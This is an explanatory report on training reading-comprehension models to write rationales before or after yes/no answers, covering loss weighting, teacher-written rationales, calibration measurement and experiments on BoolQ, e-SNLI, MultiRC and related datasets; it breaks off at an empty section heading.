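# Training reading-comprehension models to write a rationale before the answer: effects on accuracy and calibration

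## How a model is trained to justify its answer

In natural-language processing, reading comprehension is the task of answering a question from a supplied passage. Many versions use only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a contract allows subletting or whether a leaflet approves a drug for children. Developers usually get a language model to do this well by fine-tuning it, which means taking a model that already handles language in general and training it further on thousands of solved examples. Each example has an input (the passage and the question) and a target (the text the model learns to produce).

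The training target can contain only the answer, or it can also contain a rationale, which is ordinary prose that justifies the answer. Today the rationale usually comes from a larger "teacher" model, and a smaller "student" model learns to copy it. Researchers call this distillation. The verdict is the final yes or no, the part that is scored.

Training a model to reason before it answers usually improves accuracy in mathematics, but experiments on yes/no questions about a passage give much weaker support for the approach. Calibration matters as well as accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Anyone who wants to send only the doubtful cases to a human reader needs reliable confidence scores.

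### One question, three targets

Take a passage about the San Jose Sharks, an ice hockey team, which mentions that they have reached the Stanley Cup finals once and lost to Pittsburgh in 2016. The question is "Have the San Jose Sharks won a Stanley Cup?" and the answer is no. A fine-tuning set can pair that input with any of these targets:

| Format | Target text |
|---|---|
| Label-only | No |
| Rationale-first | The Sharks have played in one final, in 2016, and lost it. A team that lost its only final has never won the Cup. Answer: No |
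| Rationale-after | Answer: No. The Sharks have played in one final, in 2016, and lost it. A team that lost its only final has never won the Cup. |

A model trained only on labels outputs a single token (a word or part of one) and stops. A rationale-first model writes its explanation before its answer, so the answer depends on the explanation. A rationale-after model gives its answer first, and whoever runs it can stop generation there. The explanation can then improve the answer only through its effect on the model's weights during training.

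In *Putting on the Thinking Hats*, a survey of this kind of fine-tuning, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call writing the rationale before the answer "pre-thinking" and writing it after the answer "post-thinking", and report that pre-thinking is far more common. They also describe a multi-task variant, in which a prefix on the input determines whether the model writes a rationale or a label, so it never writes both in one output.

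The hockey item comes from *BoolQ*, a dataset that Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) built from anonymised Google searches. They kept queries that began with one of thirteen words, such as "did", "is" or "can", and had a Wikipedia page among the first five results. An annotator decided whether each question made sense, looked for a paragraph on the page that answered it, and marked the answer yes or no. This gave about 13,000 questions, and another 3,000 came from an earlier Google collection, Natural Questions. About 9,400 of the 16,000 are for training, with 3,200 each for development and testing. Questions average about 9 tokens and passages 108.

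The people who typed these searches had not seen the passage and did not know the answer, which makes their questions harder to answer without reading it than questions written by hired annotators. Always answering "yes" scores 62%, and BERT, a 2019-era model, reached only 64% when it saw the question alone. Recognizing a paraphrase is enough for fewer than 40% of the questions, and the rest need some inference. One question asks whether the speed skater Bonnie Blair's daughter made the Olympic team. The passage says only that she skated at the Olympic trials, and the answer is no because the passage would surely have mentioned it if she had made the team. A written rationale seems like it should help with questions that need this kind of inference.

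The paper reports human accuracy of 90%, against 80.4% for the best model of the time. To get the human figure, three of its authors labelled 110 random items, agreed on an answer for each, and compared their answers with the annotators' labels. They differed on eleven items, of which six were debatable and five were clear annotator mistakes. The 90% therefore measures the quality of the labels on a small sample, and a reader who agreed with the three authors on every item would also score 90% against the annotators' labels. Current models fine-tuned on labels alone score around 89 to 91%, so there is very little room left to measure improvement.

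### What the loss rewards

Training lowers a loss, and the loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target text. Write x for the passage and question and y for the verdict. Label-only training minimises −log p(y | x). For rationale-first training, with a rationale of T tokens r₁ … r_T, the loss is

L = − Σₜ log p(rₜ | x, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) − log p(y | x, r)

The sum runs over the rationale tokens, each predicted from the passage, the question and the rationale so far. The last term is the verdict, predicted from the passage, the question and the full rationale. *HEAL* (2026), a paper on distilling reasoning into small models, uses the chain rule of probability to split its objective the same way.

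A 60-token rationale with a one-token verdict gives the loss 61 terms. Many training set-ups average the loss over tokens, so the verdict gets 1/61 of the weight, or 1.6%, compared with all of it in label-only training. Some formulations sum the terms instead, as *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) does for models that judge whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. Summing restores the verdict term to its full size, but the other sixty terms still affect the same parameters, and the verdict's share of the total weight is still 1/61.

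The verdict's share of the loss can be even smaller. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) averages the loss over the whole sequence, including the passage and the question. With BoolQ's typical lengths, that is roughly 108 + 9 + 60 + 1 = 178 tokens, so the verdict's share is about half a percent.

The verdict term also trains something different than it does in label-only training. Suppose the rationale ends with "A team that lost its only final has never won the Cup". The model then gives "No" a probability of perhaps 99%, for a loss of 0.01. If the rationale has sixty tokens with an average loss of 0.5, their losses add up to 30. (These figures are only illustrative.) Nearly all the learning goes into wording the rationale, and the verdict term mostly trains the model to copy a conclusion the rationale has already stated. The model has to do the actual reading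 of the passage while predicting the rationale, at a word like "lost", and the loss gives "lost" the same weight as "the".

During training, the student predicts the answer from the teacher's rationale, but at test time it has to use its own. A student can therefore drive its answer loss close to zero and still answer badly at test time, because that loss doesn't measure how well it answers when the rationale is wrong.

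Xu and colleagues report BoolQ results consistent with this worry. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on labels alone and got accuracies of 90.7% and 89.4%. The same models scored 80.6% and 81.8%, eight to ten points lower, when trained to write a rationale before the answer and tested the same way. However, each result comes from a single run, and the two setups differed in more than target format. The label-only models used a small classification layer instead of generating a token, and the teacher model had seen the correct label when it wrote the rationales. Token weighting could be the cause of the gap or one of several causes.

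The paper's remedy keeps both losses and sets their weights by hand. One output layer classifies, another learns the rationale during training only, and the total loss is β times the classification loss plus α times the rationale loss. The model generates no rationale at test time. On BoolQ, this added 0.4 points for Llama and 1.1 for Qwen, which are negligible gains for single runs. The weights matter for smaller models. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 84.50 over seven language-understanding tasks when trained without rationales, 85.05 with α at 0.5, and 83.61 with α at 1.

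### Where the rationales come from

Very few people still write rationales by hand. The usual method is to prompt a teacher model with the passage and question, have it write a rationale and an answer, and keep the output if the answer matches the dataset's label. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, did this with GPT-3.5, retrying each question up to ten times until the answer was correct. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied the same filter to a model's own outputs, then trained that model on the ones that passed.

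The filter checks only the answer, and a teacher can reach the right answer for a bad reason, especially on yes/no questions. Suppose a teacher reasons soundly on 80 of 100 yes/no questions and guesses on the other 20. Ten guesses are right, so 90 examples pass the filter, and 11% of them have unsound rationales. With five answer options, only four guesses would pass, making up 5% of the examples kept. Retrying makes the problem worse. A teacher that guesses up to ten times on a yes/no question is right at least once 99.9% of the time, so practically all 20 guessed questions end up in the training set, and one rationale in five is unsound.

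Zelikman and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both warn that, in binary decisions, a model can give the correct answer with an incorrect rationale. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) reports that on a multiple-choice task about dates, 28% of the teacher samples with correct answers had incorrect rationales. Using only the rationales that the researchers picked by hand as sound gave results 5 to 11% worse than using every sample with a correct answer, but the hand-picked set was smaller. When the researchers cut both sets to the same size, the hand-picked one did 5 to 8% better. On that task, incorrect rationales hurt performance, but having fewer examples hurt it more.

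Filtering also discards the hard questions, because the teacher gets those wrong. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option test with no passage, it left Zelikman and colleagues with only 69.7% of the training questions. For the questions the model had failed, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for a rationale leading to that answer, and then deleted the hint from the training example. This raised the share of questions used to 86.7% and accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. The same base model trained on labels alone got 60.0%.

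Other groups show the teacher the answer from the start. *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022) puts it in the prompt before the reasoning, because this was observed to let the teacher correct small mistakes. Xu and colleagues gave their BoolQ teacher, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the label and told it to justify that label in two to five sentences without using "yes", "no" or any synonym. Showing the answer means that every question yields a rationale and lucky guesses are no longer a problem.

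Fine-tuning a model on justifications written from a known answer can make it less accurate. In the cleanest test, reported in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write solutions to 935 maths problems twice, once without seeing the answer and once with the correct answer in the prompt and a request to reach it. They kept only correct solutions in both sets and fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B on each set. On a 500-problem test, the model scored 95.2% before fine-tuning, 95.1% after fine-tuning on the solutions written without the answer, and 78.9% after fine-tuning on those written with it.

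Most of the damage came from asking the model to argue towards the answer, and seeing the answer did little by itself. When the model could still see the answer but was told to derive the solution first, the loss shrank from 16.2 points to 4.3, and two more neutral wordings reduced it to about one point. The harmful solutions tended to state the answer near the beginning and then argue towards it. Lee and colleagues took the worst of these, cut the one line where the answer first appeared, about 1.4% of the text, and retrained. This closed 83% of the gap between those solutions and solutions to the same problems written without seeing the answer.

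This penalty seems unlikely to carry over to yes/no reading comprehension. It also appeared in programming, but Lee and colleagues found none on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. Choosing between yes and no seems closer to those tests than to olympiad algebra, because a BoolQ question usually requires one inference rather than a long derivation that the model could cut short.

A different risk applies to BoolQ directly, and it comes from the bad labels. If five in 110 are plain mistakes, then something like 430 of the training items have the wrong answer, and a teacher that sees the label receives an instruction to defend it. Teachers often comply. The researchers behind *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) slipped wrong answers into the prompt of a teacher that normally sees the right one, and 59.1% of the time it followed them, about 46 points above chance. In one trace the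 correct option was C, the prompt claimed A, and the teacher duly explained why A was correct and the rest were not. A blind teacher that reads such a passage properly disagrees with the bad label, and the filter drops the item. (Unless there are ten retries, in which case it may well get in after all.)

### When a rationale is worth having

A rationale-first model has two places to go wrong. It can write a bad rationale, or it can draw the wrong verdict from a good one. Suppose a good rationale leads to the correct verdict 97% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. The 20% is lower than a coin flip because the verdict mostly follows the rationale, including off a cliff. If a share g of the rationales is good, accuracy is 0.97g + 0.20(1 − g). To match a label-only model at 88%, roughly where current models sit on BoolQ, the rationale-first model needs

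0.97g + 0.20(1 − g) = 0.88, so g = 0.68 / 0.77 ≈ 0.88

About 88% of the rationale-first model's rationales have to be good for it to match the label-only model. That threshold rises to 92% if the label-only model scores 91%, and falls to 55% if it scores 62%, which is no better than always answering "yes". Rationale-first training is therefore most likely to help on questions that a model answers badly when it has to answer at once, which agrees with the pattern that Zhu and colleagues found across eighteen tasks. Xu and colleagues measured about 81% accuracy on BoolQ with an 8-billion-parameter model. Under the same invented rates, that would mean about four in five rationales were good, well short of the 88% needed.

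This arithmetic assumes one rationale per question. Sampling several and taking the majority verdict improves accuracy when the model's errors are careless, but reduces it when the model systematically misreads. If 70% of the rationales the model might write for a question are good, a single one gives the right verdict 74% of the time and a majority of eleven gives it 96% of the time. If only 30% are good, those figures fall to 43% and 32%.

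### Measuring confidence

The standard summary of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the N answers into bins by the model's confidence. In each bin Bₘ, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by how many answers are in it:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

For example, a model might answer 60 of 100 questions with confidence 0.95 and get 51 right, an accuracy of 0.85. It answers the other 40 with confidence 0.65 and gets 24 right, an accuracy of 0.60. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. A lower ECE is better, and the best possible value is zero.

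A useless model can easily have an ECE near zero. For example, a model that answers "yes" to every BoolQ question with confidence 0.62 has almost no ECE, but its confidence doesn't distinguish answers that are likely to be right from doubtful ones. ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. Zhu and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, while Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, use bins that hold equal numbers of answers, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

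A bigger problem is what to plug in as the confidence. For a label-only model it is simply the probability of the verdict token, p(y | x), which takes one pass through the model. A rationale-after model works the same way. For a rationale-first model the equivalent quantity is

p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

with the sum running over every rationale the model could have written. Nobody can compute that, so people approximate it.

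The least compute-intensive way to estimate the model's confidence is to sample one rationale and read the probability of the verdict token that follows. Suppose 70% of the possible rationales for a question support "yes" and 30% support "no", and each gives its own verdict a probability of 99%. Averaged over rationales, the true probability of "yes" is about 0.70. A single sample gives 0.99 for "yes" most of the time and 0.99 for "no" otherwise, but never a value near 0.70, because it measures only how clearly that one rationale indicates its verdict.

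Yaldiz and colleagues found roughly this in models that reason before deciding, where "decision tokens act as extraction steps". On a content-moderation task, classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, Qwen3-8B trained on labels alone reached 88.1% accuracy with an ECE of 3.9 points, while the version that reasoned first reached 88.8% with an ECE of 10.7. Their case is related but not identical, because they trained the reasoning version by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts, rather than having it copy a teacher's rationales. Similarly, in *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025), models prompted to reason before answering were more confident, and the rise was larger when the answer was wrong. Confidence bunched near 1 causes the most trouble where a system has to set a strict threshold, for instance to keep false alarms under 1%.

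The more compute-intensive way to estimate confidence is to sample many rationales. Zhu and colleagues draw ten per question and use the winning answer's share of the votes as the confidence, so seven out of ten is 0.7. Zhang and colleagues draw 32 and average the probability of "Yes". In one of their examples, the proposed solution to an algebra problem is wrong, but a conventional label-trained scoring model gives it 0.827. The rationale they print finds the error and ends in "No", while the average over all the sampled rationales is 0.438. Fourteen "Yes" verdicts out of 32 would give that average if every verdict were nearly certain. In that case, each rationale would have a confident verdict, and the uncertainty would appear only across the set.

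Votes give only a coarse measure of confidence on yes/no questions. With ten votes, the winning side's share can take only six values, from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. An ECE computed from vote shares can also differ a great deal from one computed from verdict tokens for the same model, so it is worth checking which one a paper reports. Voting is also slow. On the same hardware, Xu and colleagues got about 415 answers a second from Llama-3.1-8B as a plain classifier and about 4 a second when it wrote a rationale first. Ten votes per question would reduce the slower rate to one answer every two or three seconds.

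## Early experiments with human-written explanations

Between 2018 and 2023, researchers who wanted explanations in their training data mostly had to pay people to write them. The models in these experiments ranged from recurrent networks to GPT-3, all much weaker than the models people fine-tune today, so their absolute scores don't show how current systems would perform. The comparisons are still useful because the explanations came from human readers instead of a larger model. Training on these explanations usually gave about the same accuracy as training on labels alone, or slightly lower. The big exception was training data that contained a misleading shortcut.

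### e-SNLI: half a million written explanations

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) was the first large collection of written explanations. Its task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). This resembles yes/no reading comprehension with a one-sentence passage and a third answer for questions the passage doesn't settle.

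To add explanations to SNLI, an existing dataset of about 570,000 labelled sentence pairs, the researchers hired 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw the two sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered, and then wrote an explanation that reused at least half of those words and added others to connect them. For a premise about an adult holding a stick and a hypothesis about an adult walking away empty-handed, one worker wrote that holding a stick means using your hands.

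Many workers also filled in templates like "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", which explain nothing. The researchers searched for these templates and collected new explanations for the 11% of the dataset that matched. They then graded 1,000 explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.6%. The rate was 19.6% for entailment, where the hypothesis often repeats the premise and leaves little to explain.

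There was a decent reason to expect training on explanations to help. SNLI hypotheses contain many words that hint at the label. "Sleeping", for instance, appears mostly in contradictions, and a model that sees only the hypothesis gets 67% of the labels right, when guessing would get about a third. Correct explanations are harder to produce from such cues. Camburu and colleagues trained one model to write explanations from the hypothesis alone and another to predict labels from it. On the first 100 test items, they counted about 7 correct explanations and 66 correct labels.

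The baseline for comparing two designs was a recurrent network trained on labels alone, which averaged 84.01% on the test set over five runs.

The predict-then-explain model keeps the baseline's classifier and adds a second component that writes an explanation, starting from the predicted label. The researchers weighted the two losses by hand, 0.6 for the label and 0.4 for the explanation, because the explanation loss would otherwise dominate. The model scored 83.96%, which is not meaningfully different from the baseline, given a standard deviation of about 0.26. It labeled 80 of the first 100 items correctly, but only about 35% of its explanations for those 80 were correct.

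The explain-then-predict design uses two networks. One reads the sentence pair and writes an explanation, and the other sees only that explanation and picks a label. Accuracy fell to 81.59%, or 81.71% for a version with attention, which lets the writing network look back at individual input words. The explanations were correct much more often, 50% of the time without attention and 64% with it. Some of the accuracy loss may have occurred because the researchers tuned this design for explanation quality and the other design for label accuracy.

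The second network got 96.83% of labels right when it read human explanations, but its accuracy fell by about 15 points when it read machine-written ones. The 96.83% is probably inflated, since explanations that open with "Just because" are nearly always about neutral pairs. Rationale-first language models face the same gap between training on human explanations and testing on machine-written ones, but unlike this network, they still have access to the passage when they answer.

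### WT5: one model that answers and explains

Two years later, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) dropped the extra networks in *WT5?!*. They started from T5, a Google model that treats every task as turning input text into output text. They put the word "explain" in front of the input and trained the model to write the label, then "explanation:", then the reason. For a film review, the target might be "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Without the word "explain", the target is only the label, so a single model can train on explained and unexplained examples together. This report calls this order rationale-after training, and later experiments varied it.

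The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, reached 92.3% on e-SNLI, against 91.6% for the best earlier system. This comparison doesn't show whether training on explanations helped, because the earlier system was a different model and the results don't include the 11-billion-parameter model trained on e-SNLI labels alone.

A better clue comes from an experiment designed to find how few explanations the model needed. It kept all the labels but removed more and more of the explanations. On e-SNLI, accuracy stayed roughly constant down to 100 explanations. If the explanations had been improving accuracy, removing nearly all of them should have lowered it.

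Crowdworkers judged that 90 of 100 explanations from the model supported the label, compared with 78 of 100 human-written explanations from the dataset. Narang and colleagues warned that this does not guarantee that an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, since the model could make up something reasonable.

### MultiRC: judging each answer option true or false

e-SNLI is only a cousin of reading comprehension. MultiRC is the real thing, with a passage, a question and true/false verdicts. Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Beyond the Surface*, built it from 871 paragraphs of news, fiction, school science texts, Wikipedia and other sources. The paragraphs average 263 tokens, more than twice the length of a BoolQ passage. About 5,800 questions need information from more than one sentence. Each question has around five answer options and any number of them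 can be correct, so picking the most plausible option isn't enough. The model has to judge every option separately.

In one passage, Susan plans a birthday party. She calls all of her friends, and she has five friends. The question is how many people Susan called, and the option "5" is true.

The explanations in MultiRC are sentences selected from the passage rather than free text. Whoever wrote a question also listed the two to four sentences needed to answer it. Other workers then looked at each of those sentences on its own, and the researchers dropped the question if a majority thought any single one was enough. For the question about Susan, the evidence is the sentence about calling all her friends and the sentence about having five, but nobody wrote down the step that connects them. The workers marked sentences for the question as a whole, so the true and false options share the same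 evidence. A free-text rationale for a false option would have to say what is wrong with it.

In WT5's format, the target for Susan's option would look roughly like "True explanation: she called all of her friends. explanation: she has five friends." The label-only target is "True".

The usual score, F1a, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated over all the answer options in the test set pooled together. Precision is the share of options the model calls true that are true, and recall is the share of true options that it finds. Flipping a coin for each option scores 47.6, and the crowdworkers that Khashabi and colleagues hired scored 81.8.

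WT5 scored 86.6 with explanations, against 87.6 for T5 without them. Narang and colleagues took the T5 score from earlier work instead of running a matched comparison, so the one-point difference could easily come from something other than the explanations. The scores do rule out a large benefit from explanations. The smaller WT5, with about 220 million parameters, scored 77.8.

MultiRC also needed far more explained examples than e-SNLI did. With 10,000 of the roughly 25,000 in the full training set, the model still picked out reasonable evidence, but with fewer, the overlap between its evidence and the human-marked text dropped to zero. Narang and colleagues suspect that copying out several separate spans takes more supervision than writing one sentence. This threshold applies only to learning to explain, because the experiment showed no improvement in the answers.

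Human raters accepted only 50% of the model's MultiRC evidence as supporting its verdict, and 51% of the dataset's own, far below the 90% on e-SNLI. But the raters saw one selected span at a time, and Khashabi and colleagues had excluded every MultiRC question that a single sentence could answer, so a fair rater would often reject the span.

### A direct comparison on MultiRC

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) ran a matched comparison in *What to Learn, and How*, training BERT on MultiRC with and without the marked sentences. Their standard rationale model has an extractor that learns to pick out the marked text and a predictor that gives the verdict with all other text blanked out. They ran the same comparison on e-SNLI and on FEVER, where the model decides whether a Wikipedia extract supports or refutes a claim, a task that is also close to yes/no reading comprehension. The scores are plain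 accuracy, so they can't be compared with the F1a figures above.

| Dataset | Label-only | Standard rationale model | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

The standard way of using the evidence lost about a point on MultiRC and two on e-SNLI, and gained half a point on FEVER. The best variant gained three points on MultiRC. That gain was statistically significant, as was the smaller one on FEVER. But this variant was the best of 72 configurations, so some of the three points probably came from luck in the search. The changes that helped most on MultiRC were penalizing the extractor more for missing marked text, choosing whole sentences, and giving the predictor the full passage with the chosen text tagged as important.

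When Carton and colleagues gave the label-only model just the human-marked sentences at test time, its accuracy rose from 68% to 74%, so even perfect evidence selection improved this model's accuracy by about six points. In some cases, the marked sentences misled the model. It got 26% of the examples wrong when given only those sentences, but would have gotten 27% of that group right with the whole passage. These figures imply that the human evidence corrected about 13 verdicts in every 100 and made about 7 wrong that had been right.

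A separate MultiRC experiment in *Why do you think that?* (2020) supports the same conclusion. Its models select a sentence as their rationale. Training them on human-marked evidence raised the share of selected sentences that matched the evidence from 36% to 80% for false options that the model correctly rejected. The best verdict accuracy did not change, so the model could apparently reject a wrong option without selecting the right sentence.

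There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for BoolQ from these years. The closest is the 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues described in the previous section. It used machine-written rationales, and label-only training did better there too.

### Planting a misleading cue

Explanations did clearly help in one setting. In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) deliberately added misleading cues to the training data to test whether explanations would keep a model from relying on them.

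The experiments used four two-way classification tasks. The first was e-SNLI, with its labels reduced to true and false. In the other three, the model judges whether a claim about the world is true (CREAK), which of two sentences makes more sense (ComVE), or whether a social media post is offensive (SBIC). e-SNLI is the closest to reading comprehension, though none of the tasks has a passage longer than a sentence.

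The researchers planted each cue by filtering the training set. For the plural-noun cue, they chose 500 examples with the positive label in which the first noun is plural, and 500 with the negative label in which it isn't. A model can label all 1,000 correctly by checking that one noun. The other cues were long inputs, a present-tense first verb, and membership in a group of similar texts found by a clustering program. A human reader would struggle to notice the last of these. The 500-item test set kept its natural mix, so the cues did not predict the label there, and a model that relied on one lost accuracy.

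The model was GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. One copy was trained on labels alone, and the other wrote a human-style explanation before its answer. The table shows accuracy on the natural test set. The columns with a cue show the average over the different cues.

| Task | No cue, label-only | No cue, with explanations | Cue planted, label-only | Cue planted, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
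| ComVE | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| CREAK | 84.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 79.1 |
| e-SNLI | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| SBIC | 79.0 | 75.0 | 67.9 | 70.4 |

With clean training data, explanations lowered accuracy by one to four points on three of the tasks and raised it by less than a point on CREAK. The 2.4-point drop on e-SNLI is only 12 of 500 test answers, so I wouldn't draw conclusions from any one of these differences. When the training data contained a planted cue, models trained with explanations scored 13 points higher than label-only models on e-SNLI and 10 points higher on CREAK. Explanations made almost no difference on ComVE, where the label-only model had barely learned to use the cue.

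These cues are the worst case because they predict the label perfectly. When Ludan and colleagues weakened one of them on e-SNLI, explanations improved accuracy only once the correlation between cue and label passed about 0.8. Without a cue, explanations lowered accuracy, especially in smaller models. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 lost an average of 1.75 points, and the smallest GPT-3 model lost 13.2 points. Ludan and colleagues attributed this difference to small models writing worse explanations.

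By contrast, Ross, Peters and Marasovic (2022) concluded in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that training a model to explain itself can make it less robust. According to Ludan and colleagues, that work used two datasets with naturally occurring artifacts, where researchers don't control the strength of the shortcut. This could explain the disagreement, but it also suggests that the planted cues make explanations look more helpful than they would be in practice.

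Protection against shortcuts in the question would probably help little on BoolQ, because a model given only the question barely beats always answering "yes". The passages could still contain shortcuts.

### From paid writers to machine-written explanations

None of these trials could show whether the explanations had disappointing results because people wrote them. Human explanations were expensive, so most training examples got just one, and its quality depended on a crowdworker paid by the task. MultiRC had no written reasoning. A strong language model could cheaply write a full justification for every example, or several if needed, and these might work better.

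In an early experiment, Ludan and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten examples with human-written explanations, then had it write explanations for the remaining examples with the correct labels provided. When the training data contained planted cues, training on these machine-written explanations gained 8.3 points over training on labels alone on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI. Human-written explanations gained 10.0 and 13.1 points. The machine-written explanations were nearly as good, which is impressive given their lower cost, but the experiment tested resistance to bad data, not ordinary reading.

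Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) later ran a much larger test on reading comprehension in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*. They had Hunyuan-turbo, a commercial Chinese model, write about 252,000 rationales for 34 Chinese datasets, again showing it the correct label. They cleaned the labels first, because wrong labels had produced rambling and incoherent rationales. Then they fine-tuned Qwen1.5 models of several sizes, with three runs for each setting.

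Models trained on labels alone scored higher than models trained to write a rationale first. On reading comprehension, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 87.5 with label-only training and 84.9 with rationale-first training, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 90.4 and 87.5. The gap was wider on a second reading task that also requires common sense, where the 32-billion-parameter model scored 94.4 with label-only training and 85.6 with rationale-first training. Training models to write the rationale after the answer also produced lower scores than label-only training on both tasks.

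Shi and colleagues examined 400 cases in which a 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly when it answered directly but incorrectly when it reasoned first. Half the cases came from the common-sense reading task. Most of the errors were misreadings rather than bad logic: the model analysed the text piece by piece, misread one piece, and reasoned consistently from that mistake. The only method that beat label-only training every time used a separate loss for the label, so the long rationales couldn't outweigh it. On the first reading task, this method gained 0.3 points at 7 billion parameters and 0.1 at 32 billion.

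## Placing the rationale before or after the answer

Three papers from 2022 and 2023 made it popular to train small models on a large model's rationales.

*Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* introduced Fine-tune-CoT, where CoT stands for chain of thought, a rationale written before the answer. The teacher was GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, and the students were smaller GPT-3 models. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, a 6.7-billion-parameter student scored 15.0% when trained only on labels and 33.3% when trained to write the rationale first.

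Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, had GPT-3 write thirty rationales for every training question, kept those that reached the right answer, and trained OPT-1.3B to write a rationale and then an answer. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option test with no reading passage, accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 63.0% when the model was trained on labels alone.

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, used the multi-task variant described earlier, which makes the verdict and the rationale separate tasks, so the model could write only the verdict at test time. On ANLI, a deliberately hard inference dataset, the accuracy of a T5 model with 220 million parameters rose from 43.6% to 49.6%.

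### Results that got less attention

The same papers report some poor results for rationale-first training on tasks closer to yes/no reading comprehension than arithmetic is. Fine-tune-CoT lowered accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions with no passage (one asks whether it is safe to wear sandals in snow). The 6.7-billion-parameter student scored 65.2% with label-only training and 55.0% with rationale-first training, compared with 50% for random guessing. Training on eight rationales per question raised rationale-first accuracy to only 58.2%.

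The teacher is the likely cause. It scored 53.6% on StrategyQA, so many of the rationales that passed the answer filter had probably reached the right answer by luck. A student trained on labels alone did better on the task than the teacher. The pattern was the same on CommonsenseQA, where the student fell from 76.2% to 56.8% and the teacher scored 61.8%.

Li and colleagues' gains depended on the number of rationales per question. With one, their student model scored 50.0% on OpenbookQA, a four-option test of elementary science, compared with 60.2% when trained on labels alone. With thirty, it scored 67.0%, and fifty did no better.

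Their closest experiment to a yes/no question about a passage used IMDB film reviews, where the model decides whether a review is positive. Label-only training scored 96.1% and rationale-first training 95.5%. They also tested both models on reviews that annotators had edited slightly, usually to reverse the correct answer. The label-only model fell to 81.6% on these, while the rationale-first model scored 92.0%. This agrees with the experiments on planted cues, where rationales didn't help on ordinary test items but helped a lot when surface cues no longer predicted the answer.

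Hsieh and colleagues also trained a model to write the rationale and then the label in one sequence. It scored 43.5% on ANLI, the same as label-only training, so the whole six-point gain came from splitting the tasks. On e-SNLI, label-only training scored 88.4%, the single sequence 88.9% and separate tasks 89.5%. Rationales seemed to help most when the model did not have to write one before answering.

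### The same rationale in two positions

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained each student model twice on the same rationales, once with the rationale before the answer and once with it after. If a student benefits because it reasons before answering, the rationale-after version should lose the benefit, since it gives its answer first.

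The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct (an open model with 7 billion parameters), received each question with its correct answer and wrote a rationale supporting that answer. The rationales averaged 36 tokens. The students were GPT-2 (the largest version, with about 1.5 billion parameters), Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B. The datasets were CommonsenseQA, OpenbookQA and QuaRel, whose two-option questions compare physical quantities. For example, one QuaRel question describes a car that got warmer after driving in sand than in a parking lot, and asks which surface had more resistance.

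| Dataset | Student | Label-only | Rationale-first | Rationale-after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | GPT-2 | 63.1 | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| | Phi-1.5 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| | Gemma-2B | 68.5 | 70.6 | 72.6 |
| OpenbookQA | GPT-2 | 60.2 | 69.7 | 70.3 |
| | Phi-1.5 | 56.8 | 63.5 | 72.5 |
| | Gemma-2B | 58.2 | 65.9 | 68.9 |
| QuaRel | GPT-2 | 59.1 | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| | Phi-1.5 | 76.8 | 80.0 | 81.4 |
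| | Gemma-2B | 73.4 | 74.9 | 78.2 |

Rationale-after training did best in all nine comparisons. Rationale-first training beat label-only training by 5.0 points on average, and moving the rationale after the answer added another 3.3.

The individual gaps are less reliable than the overall pattern. OpenbookQA has 500 test questions and QuaRel has 514, so chance alone can easily move a score by two points, and the gaps between the two orders range from 0.6 to 9.0 points. GPT-2's three label-only scores also match, to within about 0.1 points, the ones Li and colleagues published for OPT-1.3B on the same three datasets. That may be a coincidence, but the Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B rows are safer to rely on.

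### Scrambled, masked and trimmed rationales

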